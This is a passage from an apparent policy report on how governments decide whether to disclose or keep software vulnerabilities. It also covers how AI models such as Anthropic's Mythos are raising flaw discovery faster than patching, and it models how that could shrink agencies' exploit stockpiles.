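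The members first consider how widely people use the product, how much they rely on it, what an attacker needs and how much damage the attacker could do. They would probably agree that the answers favour disclosure here, because the flaw works without being combined with other flaws and control of the router exposes everything that passes through it. But they may not have all the facts. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter Zero Day that even a product's maker struggles to assess such risks, because other firms may have built the same code into medical devices or banking machines without telling the maker.

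The members would then estimate the chance that someone else will find or acquire the flaw. The NSA's representative might say that a skilled team needed eight months to find it. Homeland Security's might answer that foreign spies search routers intensively. Researchers have measured how often two parties find the same flaw, but their rates differ widely, so both members could defend their estimates.

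They could also disagree about whether disclosure would protect people. Attackers can compare the patched software with the old version to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. If half of the US owners had still not installed the patch after a year, disclosure would leave 150,000 routers open to a flaw that criminals know about. If the government keeps the flaw secret, all 300,000 stay unpatched, but they are exposed only if someone else finds it. A member who puts that chance at 5% would calculate an expected exposure of 15,000 routers and vote for secrecy. Above 50%, the same calculation favours disclosure.

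A defender has a good answer to that calculation, which is that the flaw will probably come out eventually and slow owners will be just as slow to patch then, so secrecy postpones much of the harm instead of preventing it. Meanwhile, a foreign intelligence service that found the flaw could use it quietly against the water utilities, and even careful owners would have no patch to install. A member who gives more weight to espionage than to ordinary crime could therefore vote to disclose even at a 5% chance.

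The board must also consider the value of the operation, whether the agency has another way to get the information, and the damage to relations with companies and allies if the secret came out. If the CIA already has a source inside the trading company, the flaw adds less. If it doesn't, the Defense Department could argue that missile parts matter more than a possible attack on routers. The State Department might worry about relations with Germany, where the router's maker is based, and the Commerce Department that foreign customers would stop trusting American products. The members have no common unit for comparing a missile shipment with a clinic's stolen records. They might let the agency use the flaw against this one target for six months, while advising utilities to block internet access to their routers' login pages, though an attentive adversary could guess from that advice where to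 look for the flaw.

### Flaws that the board may never review

The charter makes exceptions for agreements with foreign governments and private companies that limit what the US may disclose. For example, an agency can buy a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement that bars it from telling the software's maker. The agency keeps its own record of such flaws and reports them to the board's chair. The other members receive only the number of such flaws from each agency. The annex that describes the exceptions is classified.

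Non-disclosure agreements matter most when the seller intends to sell the same flaw again, because if one buyer discloses it and the maker issues a patch, the seller loses every customer for it. An exclusive buyer can disclose a flaw without hurting the seller's other sales. The exception for these agreements therefore covers some of the flaws that other people are most likely to have.

An agency can also buy access to a device without learning how the exploit works. After a contractor opened the San Bernardino iPhone in 2016, the FBI said it had not bought the rights to the technical details and so could not submit the flaw for a meaningful review. The same applies to rented spyware such as Graphite, because the supplier operates the exploits. The government can therefore pay to use a zero-day for years without having anything the charter requires it to submit.

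No law requires the process to exist, and Congress has legislated only on reporting. Under a 2019 provision in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit must tell the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days. The provision does not expressly cover a change in how the board decides. A president could reverse the default from disclosure to secrecy by replacing the charter. Healey told Zetter Zero Day in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the Trump administration doing so. The government does not appear to have announced any change to the VEP in 2025 or 2026, though Healey and Daniel now argue that AI will soon discover so many flaws that the process must change.

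### The public record

Under the 2019 law, the Director of National Intelligence must give the intelligence committees a classified report every year. It covers how many flaws agencies submitted, how many the government disclosed and how many it excluded from review. A public appendix must show how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have patched.

Only one such appendix appears to be public, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2025. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were first-time submissions, and 10 were flaws that the board had kept secret in an earlier year and then reconsidered. The number that makers later patched "is unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.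 Without it, an agency cannot easily judge whether disclosing the next flaw would protect anyone.

Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the VEP. Readers cannot confirm this from the appendix because it omits the number of flaws kept secret. If the 29 first-time disclosures were 90% of that year's new submissions, the board kept about three flaws, but if they were half, it kept 29. Either figure would leave out flaws exempt from review, and a count gives an iPhone flaw ready for use in an exploit chain the same weight as a minor bug in an obscure program.

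The 10 reconsidered flaws show that the yearly review does sometimes end in disclosure, and that the government had decided at least once before to keep those flaws secret, leaving the products unpatched. The appendix does not explain what changed. If the board disclosed the flaws because other attackers had begun using them, the public would learn something about the risk that others will find flaws the government keeps secret. If the agencies had stopped needing them, the review would look less like a safeguard. An aide to Wyden complained that the public cannot tell how often agencies that hack outvote agencies that defend against hacking.

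### EternalBlue and the leaked iPhone kit

The most damaging known failure involved EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker run code on a machine over the network without the user doing anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years, and that officials had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft once it learned that the tool had been stolen.

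Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment. WannaCry copied itself from one vulnerable machine to the next and reached some 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it forced hospitals to cancel appointments and turn ambulances away. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* puts the cost to the National Health Service at an estimated £92 million. The US and UK governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russia attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, which used the same exploit along with stolen passwords and spread around the world.

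When WannaCry spread, the flaw was already an n-day, and computers with the March patch were safe from its exploit. The NSA's defenders can fairly blame slow patching for much of the damage, but owners had eight weeks to install the patch and could have had years if the NSA had reported the flaw early. The theft also spared the attackers the work of writing a reliable exploit. A board that considers only whether a rival could find the flaw independently will underestimate the risk, because a rival could also steal it from the agency.

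Something similar may have happened to a set of iPhone exploits called Coruna. In March 2026 Google and the mobile security firm iVerify published analyses of the kit, which could silently infect an iPhone running an older version of iOS when its owner visited a web page. It contained five complete exploit chains that used 23 flaws (Schneier 2026, citing Wired). Google had first seen fragments of it in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using them. Foreign spies and criminals seeking money later obtained it, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), and attackers used it in Ukraine and China.

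The kit's origin is disputed. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, called it "very likely" a US government tool because it resembled code that researchers had previously linked to the US. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found no evidence in the published reports of shared code to support that link, according to Briefly's *Kaspersky no signs Coruna iPhone exploit kit made by US*. Two former L3Harris employees gave more direct evidence, telling TechCrunch that the company's Trenchant division had developed at least part of the kit. Both knew the company's iPhone tools but spoke anonymously. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold exploit components to a Russian broker, is an obvious suspect for the leak, though TechCrunch was speculating when it made that connection.

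Even if Trenchant wrote the kit, the VEP board may not have reviewed the flaws it exploits. Trenchant made exploits for allied governments as well as the US, and the public does not know which ones the US bought or on what terms. The charter's safeguards apply when the government learns of a flaw, but by then a contractor may have held a working exploit for months, and anyone with access to its systems could have copied it.

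### The British and Canadian processes

The UK published its Equities Process in November 2018, a year after the US charter. The process belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which also contains the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend their networks. The test for keeping a flaw secret is whether there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the UK's surveillance watchdog. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said a flaw might also be kept secret because disclosing it could make the product's users less safe, for instance if the maker could not fix it.

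Canada's equivalent is *CSE's Equities Management Framework*, from the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which likewise combines signals intelligence with cyber defence. The framework's criteria resemble the American ones and also include whether the maker is able and willing to fix the flaw and whether CSE has another tool that would achieve the same result.

| | US | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
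| Who decides | Board drawn from ten departments and agencies | GCHQ's Equity Board, with a chair usually from the NCSC | Board with one chair from cyber defence and one from signals intelligence |
| If members disagree | Vote, then appeal to the National Security Council | Committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive | Heads of the two branches, then the chief of CSE |
| Review of a kept flaw | Yearly | Within 12 months | Within 12 months |
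| Outside scrutiny | Reports to Congress's intelligence committees | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | An independent review agency and a committee of parliamentarians |

The UK gives its defenders the strongest formal position, since they usually chair the board and always chair the committee above it. In Canada neither side can overrule the other, and unresolved disputes go to the chief, who is responsible for both. The US includes departments with no role in hacking, such as Commerce and Treasury, while the UK and Canada largely do not. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the UK's publication of its process in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, but objected that nearly all the deciders came from the intelligence community. Responding to a related criticism, Levy said that a separate NCSC would see fewer of the flaws that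 other agencies found and have less say in what happened to them. That is a plausible reason to give defenders a seat, but it doesn't explain why other departments should be excluded.

British oversight goes further than American reporting because inspectors can examine actual decisions. The commissioner, a senior judge, began this work at GCHQ's request, and regulations gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among several duties the office took on without extra money. The office's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million, and the office warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

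IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes the first inspections. The inspectors attended a meeting of the Equity Board and found evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws, but they questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. That combined risk can be much higher than the risk from any one flaw. If an agency keeps 20 flaws and each has an independent 5% chance of rediscovery within a year, the chance that someone rediscovers at least one is about 64%. Theft adds to the risk because one thief can take the whole collection. The published US criteria also apply to one flaw at a time, so a board could make 23 defensible decisions and still leave an agency holding a kit as dangerous as Coruna.

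## How much has AI done so far to find and fix flaws?

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws found, but repairs have not kept up. The largest public count comes from Anthropic (2026), the US company that develops the Claude models. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 patches. Some companies that search their own code have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 in a single release of its Firefox browser.

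### How an AI agent finds and repairs a flaw

Before AI, much of the automated search for flaws relied on fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records any that make it crash. This takes little effort, but the fuzzer has no information about what the code is for. It can run a faulty line millions of times without hitting the combination of values that triggers the fault. Anthropic reports that automated tests had run one line of FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, five million times without exposing a 16-year-old flaw.

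An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to open files and run programs. It can find a flaw by reading the code. One flaw on Anthropic's list was in the encryption library that Firefox uses. The code allowed for 22 optional items in the exchange that sets up a secure connection, but 23 were possible. If all 23 were present, the program would write past the end of the memory set aside for them, and attackers can sometimes use such an error to take control. Anyone reading the code can spot the mistake by counting the items, whereas a fuzzer would have to generate a valid exchange with all 23 by chance.

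Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) explains that AI tools can detect when code contradicts its own comments, breaks the rules of the protocol it implements or misuses another project's library. They can also check versions of a program written for machines that the developers' other tools do not support.

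The agent then has to confirm that the flaw is real. It can write an input that should trigger the flaw, run the program and check what happens. Other agents can look for reasons why the flaw isn't real, such as an earlier check in the code that blocks the dangerous value. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system in which more than 100 specialised agents find possible flaws, argue over them and try to prove them. It helped researchers find 16 new flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins, including four critical ones that let an attacker run code remotely. In one of Microsoft's tests, it also found all 21 planted flaws with no false alarms, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

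Finally, the agent can draft a repair. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a product that writes a small change for each confirmed flaw and leaves a developer to approve it. The developer has to check that the change closes the flaw without breaking other software that relies on the old behaviour. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a few of the patches Anthropic's tools proposed for curl were almost exactly right, but that more often people had to work through an overlong report and write the fix themselves.

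### Project Glasswing and Firefox

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because attackers could have used it to find and exploit flaws. It gave about 50 partner organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing to let them repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders cannot check most of these results, because the partners kept the details private until they could release patches.

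More evidence is available on open-source software. Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce its models' findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% valid. This is good evidence that the models seldom invent flaws, but weaker evidence that the flaws are dangerous, because somebody may have already reported a "valid" flaw, or it may be in code that attackers can rarely reach. The reviewed findings are also not a random sample, since Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious.

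The models also overrate severity. In the May update, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid but agreed with the rating for only 62.4%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

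Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The number of patches is therefore uncertain, but even the higher count is small compared with the number of reports.

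Mozilla's results are easier to check because it shipped the repairs. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. But SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* pointed out that the release notes listed only about 40 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) and credited three to Claude. SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor. That is possible, but Mozilla often groups many internally found bugs under one CVE, so the low count is not enough to show it.

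Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found every one of the 271 flaws. Elite researchers also found many of the flaws in an agency's stockpile. The change for Mozilla was how much of this work it could do in a few weeks.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

Stenberg's experience with curl is the best-known evidence against the larger claims for Mythos. In May 2026 he received a Mythos analysis of about 178,000 lines of curl's code, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, which was low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

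Curl was an unusually hard target. Developers had fuzzed and audited it for years, and over the previous eight to ten months other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including at least a dozen or so for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that all modern models were good at finding flaws, and that any project that hadn't used them yet would probably find a huge number.

The Mythos scan did not find every flaw in curl, either. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a community effort after the scan found 18 flaws, one of them 25 years old. A single clean scan, even by a leading model, is therefore poor evidence that a program has no flaws left.

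In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl another 45 vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. About 91% of the reports described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. Anthropic's 94.2% figure comes from other reviewers and other software, but the curl results also depend heavily on what counts as a vulnerability.

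In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates the ability to find a flaw from the ability to write an exploit for it. To measure exploit writing, Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which require a model to build exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The result matters to agencies because they need working exploits.

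Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of published flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch thought the clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, both of which save human reviewers time.

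Even if Epoch is right that Mythos was no great leap in discovery, makers and agencies still face a real change. Many models, including some that anyone can use, would then be able to find flaws, and the number found would depend largely on how much people spend on searching.

### Where the queue forms

Before users are safe from a flaw, someone has to find it, check that it is real and report it to the maintainer. The maintainer then has to write a patch and release a new version, and users have to install it. The table shows how far the flaws on Anthropic's open-source dashboard had got through these stages by 2 November 2026.

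| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 had no outside review |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not counted |

The first delay comes at triage, which means deciding which findings are real and which are urgent. About 28,000 findings had reached neither an outside reviewer nor a maintainer. Confirmed flaws also wait, because Anthropic and its reviewers lack the capacity to write them all up. The delay gives others time to find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

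The second queue consists of flaws waiting to be patched, and it is growing. Maintainers had acknowledged at least 3,000 flaws that they had not yet patched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Between then and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day while maintainers patched about three, and the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these may be false alarms or bugs that nobody intends to fix, and Anthropic probably misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

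In May Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies can assign staff to patching, and customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, mostly in their own code.

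Money and staff do not eliminate the backlog of unpatched flaws, however. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, viewed a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical flaws and 141 "important" ones in SharePoint, which companies and governments use to share documents. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to close the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. They were working towards 31 May, when they assumed the rest of the world would have caught up. Most of the critical and important flaws Mythos had found across products such as Microsoft 365 and Teams were still unpatched.

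Microsoft later released far more patches, fixing more than 200 flaws in its monthly update in June, which experts called a record at the time, and more than 600 in July. It would not tell ProPublica how many of the flaws discussed at the meeting it had fixed, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the backlog remains.

The SharePoint team planned to fix critical flaws first, important ones in August, and then about 300 moderate ones. Fixing flaws in order of severity is normal practice, but it may underrate minor flaws that attackers can combine. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that four low-severity flaws chained together could equal one high-severity flaw. Mythos had chained several Linux flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Microsoft replied that it had long considered chaining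 when assessing flaws. Only seven of the flaws it patched in July were rated low or moderate, but hackers were already using one of those seven.

A finished patch then has to reach users. Curl's team received the Mythos report on 6 May and scheduled publication of the one confirmed flaw for the next release in late June. Each product that contains curl also has to ship the new version, and Stenberg estimates that there are thirty billion installations. A phone may get it in a routine update, but a router its maker no longer supports may never get it. Anthropic's dashboard covers flaws only until the maintainer releases a patch, so it leaves out what may be the largest backlog, the released patches that have not yet reached users.

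### Overloaded maintainers and the end of some bounties

Many projects and companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because people were using AI to send in invented flaws in hope of a reward, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments for much the same reason, heise online's *Due to AI* reported.

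Stenberg says the invented reports had practically disappeared from curl's inbox by spring. The reports that replaced them are mostly accurate, but they are harder to handle because somebody has to read and act on each one. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg described its main maintainers as strained and overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, before a patch exists, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws.

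In September the chipmaker Intel removed rewards of up to $100,000 from its bug bounty programme and would not explain why. Cimpanu (2026), in *Intel ends paid bug bounties*, suspected this was an early sign that companies would use the flood of AI reports as a reason to cut their bounties, though that is a guess about Intel's motive. Researchers who find a serious flaw in an Intel chip can no longer expect a reward for reporting it to Intel, while exploit brokers still pay for flaws that are kept secret.

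### What attackers have done with the new flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined both the discovery of software flaws and their exploitation by attackers. The number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), an article about the study in The Record. Attackers exploited 141 of the year's newly published flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

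Google attributed the rise in attacks to the rapid use of known flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Attackers may find it easier to have AI work out a flaw from its patch than to search for a new one.

AI-found flaws may also be more useful to attackers on average. Google found that they were more likely than other flaws to let an attacker run code remotely, according to Kovacs's *Google* (2026) in SecurityWeek. Few are known to have been used in attacks so far. VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI and found confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3%. Joos (2026) described this in The Decoder as roughly the rate for flaws in general. Such counts again leave out undetected attacks.

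In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity found that the number of published flaws rose by more than 560% for Google's Chrome browser in early 2026 and by about 157% for Mozilla's products. He thought the pattern fitted wider use of AI but cautioned that nobody could attribute all of the growth to AI.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

Makers can also change how they write or run software so that a whole class of mistakes becomes impossible or harmless. Stenberg has not seen AI report any new kind of flaw in curl, only new cases of familiar ones. Measures against familiar mistakes should therefore also work against the flaws AI finds.

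The most important class is memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a task, or uses memory it has already released. About seven in ten of the CVEs publicly listed on Anthropic's dashboard in November were memory errors. Languages such as C rely on the programmer to avoid them. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects most code that could cause these errors, and other checks stop the program before it reads or writes out of bounds. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its developers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages.

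The benefit of memory-safe languages varies between programs. Stenberg calculated that one would probably have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 confirmed flaws in 2026, or 17%. Curl is written in C, but its developers had already added many safeguards against memory errors. AI has also made it cheaper to convert old code. In autumn 2026 someone used AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust in about three weeks, reportedly for $8,600. During those weeks, the original project made about 200 bug fixes that the copy still lacked. A company that adopts such a copy also has to maintain it for years, at additional cost.

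Hardware can limit the damage from memory errors in code that nobody has rewritten. With memory tagging, the chip gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags, and a program can use a block only if it has the matching tag. If a faulty program tries to use the wrong block, the tags will usually differ and the chip will stop the program. An attacker who has to guess a tag succeeds about once in 16 tries, and each wrong guess causes a crash that someone may notice. An attack that needs two such guesses works about once in 256 tries.

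Google's Pixel 8 offered memory tagging in 2023, though owners generally have to switch it on. In September 2025 Apple built a stricter version into the iPhone 17, where it always protects the kernel and dozens of other system programs. Apple tried to adapt exploit chains from earlier attacks to the new protection and reported that it could not get any of them to work. That result is encouraging, but Apple ran the test itself and used chains designed for older phones. Memory tagging also doesn't protect the many phones that lack the necessary chip, or guard against flaws that involve no memory error. Intel (2026) says it is contributing its own memory-tagging technology for personal computers and servers.

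The most demanding method is formal verification, which uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tries, a proof can cover every input that meets its assumptions. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Formal verification has been too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

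A proof covers only the property and conditions in its statement. For example, a proof might show that a library cannot make a memory error when it runs as a single thread with inputs below a set size. That proof gives no assurance about larger inputs, multiple threads or a program that misuses the library.

A proof of memory safety would also miss logic errors. One of the most serious flaws that Mythos found let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. The flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The code accepted certificates that it should have rejected, and it could do so without any memory error.

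## Will the supply of usable exploits run out?

The supply of zero-days for phones and browsers that their makers keep up to date will probably shrink a lot, though perhaps not within two years and not to nothing. Old devices and poorly maintained software will stay easy to break into for much longer. The outcome depends mainly on how fast makers remove flaws compared with how fast agencies and their suppliers find them, and AI speeds up both.

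### How long secret flaws lasted before AI

The best evidence on how long a secret flaw lasts comes from a private group of exploit developers that opened its collection to researchers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the US research institute RAND, examined more than 200 of the group's flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. Outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of the flaws a year. Federal Times (2017) noted that 40% were still unknown to the public, and that the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days. A team could therefore spend about three weeks on an exploit and reasonably hope to use it for years.

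The flaws' lifespans varied widely around the average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). That is close to what would happen if every flaw faced the same risk of exposure each year, whatever its age. With an average life of 6.9 years, a constant risk would expose the first quarter in about 2.0 years and leave the last quarter hidden after 9.6. The first quarter actually became public somewhat faster, probably because some flaws were easier to find than others.

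*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery. The researchers used records of flaws reported to makers to see how often more than one person had found the same flaw. The rate was 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. These figures come from a revised version of the paper. Soon after publishing the original, Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes in it in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017).

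The studies' results differ partly because they sampled different flaws. RAND's sample came from professionals who wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to prefer flaws that few others would notice. The makers' records also include flaws that were easy to find, in products that many bounty hunters were searching at once. More than 60% of the rediscovery in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report, which suggests that researchers were often looking at the same new code or trying the same new technique.

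Ablon warned in slides for the Black Hat security conference that the period a study covers can also change the rediscovery rate significantly. In RAND's data, the rate was under 1% over 90 days but about 40% over 14 years. Neither study could count spy agencies that found a flaw and kept quiet, so both may understate how often two parties secretly know of the same one.

Both sets of data end by 2017, when people searched for flaws with fuzzers and other simple tools. An incident in October 2026 suggests how much has changed. Several parties using an OpenAI model found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team was preparing repaired versions of PHP for its users. One of the original researchers had told the team that something was coming in PHP, and the team independently found the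 same flaw that night. The tip made the search much easier, and one case cannot establish a new rate. But an agency that plans on keeping a flaw for 6.9 years is relying on a figure from before such searches were possible.

### A model of an agency's stockpile

A simple model illustrates how strongly the stockpile depends on the speed of repair. Its numbers are invented, apart from one based on RAND's average. Suppose programmers introduce g new flaws a year into a phone's software. Defenders find and fix the hidden flaws at a yearly rate f, so the average flaw lasts 1/f years. RAND's average of 6.9 years gives an f of 0.145. An agency finds a share s of the hidden flaws each year and tells nobody.

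The pool of hidden flaws settles at g/f, the size at which as many flaws leave as enter. The agency therefore finds s·g/f flaws a year. Defenders fix the flaws in its stock at the rate f, so the stock settles at s·g/f². The f is squared because faster repair both leaves the agency fewer flaws to find and shortens the life of the ones it has.

| Scenario | g | s | f | Hidden pool | Agency's stock | Chance that a three-flaw chain survives a year |
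|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0.03 | 0.145 | 690 | 143 | 65% |
| Defenders use AI | 100 | 0.03 | 1 | 100 | 3 | 5% |
| Defenders and the agency use AI, and programmers add twice as many flaws | 200 | 0.3 | 1 | 200 | 60 | 5% |

When f is 1, the average flaw lasts one year, and about 37% last longer. Even so, the agency's stock falls from 143 to 3. Three flaws may not be enough for an attack. If a chain needs one flaw of each of three kinds, and each flaw the agency holds is equally likely to be of any kind, three flaws make a complete chain only 22% of the time.

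The last column shows what happens to a chain the agency has already built. If defenders find the three flaws independently, the chance that all three survive a year is e^(-3f). The average life of the chain drops from about 2.3 years to four months. NSO Group's practice of holding several exploits suggests that spares help. With one spare for every link, the chance of having a working chain after a year rises from 5% to about 22%, but the agency then has to find six flaws instead of three.

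The model depends on several assumptions:

- **A constant flow of new flaws.** In reality, g jumps when a maker releases a major new version.
- **Independent discovery.** A maker that finds one flaw in a chain often examines the neighbouring code and finds another, so real chains may die sooner.
- **No double counting.** The formula lets the agency "find" flaws that it already holds, which overstates the stock when s is large. A corrected formula, s·g/(f(s+f)), gives 118, 3 and 46 instead of 143, 3 and 60.
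- **Immediate repair.** The model treats a flaw as gone once defenders find it, though the target's phone may not receive the patch for months.
- **Equal difficulty.** Defenders are equally likely to find every flaw.

The model's weakest assumption is that all flaws are equally hard to find. Once AI has found the easy ones, the rest will be harder to find, so f should fall and the stock should shrink more slowly than the model predicts. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early empirical paper by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, cites a similar argument that testing a large system brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. An agency that holds mostly hard-to-find flaws would keep them longer. But if it uses the same AI models as the maker, it will tend to find the same flaws and lose them sooner.

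The value of f is also uncertain. If f were 0.057, RAND's yearly rate of rediscovery, the stock before AI would be more than 900. Nobody has measured an f of 1 for any product. So the model cannot predict how many exploits an agency will have, but it shows which changes would matter most.

### Green's forecast

The cryptographer Matthew Green expects something like the second scenario. He wrote in *Everything is about to "go dark"* on 14 August 2026 that major pieces of software were "likely to run out of remotely-exploitable bugs" over the next two years.

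His argument starts from the San Bernardino case. Afterward, agencies pressed less urgently for built-in access because they could buy tools such as GrayKey and Pegasus. Apple and Google closed flaws as soon as they learned of them, but people looking for new ones consistently stayed ahead.

Green thinks AI will end that lead. The US government temporarily blocked exports of Anthropic's Mythos model, but he considers the ban mostly pointless because OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot have since shown they can also build models that find flaws. Any software maker can therefore search its own products. Makers are working through a backlog of flaws that sometimes goes back decades, and they are adding AI checks to their build systems to examine new code before people use it. In the stockpile model, the backlog work raises f and the checks lower g.

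Green expects a ceiling on the number of useful flaws, but he does not claim that makers will find every flaw, and he doubts that anyone could calculate how many there are. He limits the forecast to advanced, well-maintained devices and software. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, points out that agencies would lose access even if encryption did not improve, because the software around it would be harder to break.

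Green offers no calculation for his two-year estimate and says only that it "does feel likely" that the ceiling will come soon. His forecast covers only remote attacks, so police could keep unlocking seized phones by cable after remote hacking became rare. Green's larger worry is that governments will respond by demanding built-in access.

### Four replies

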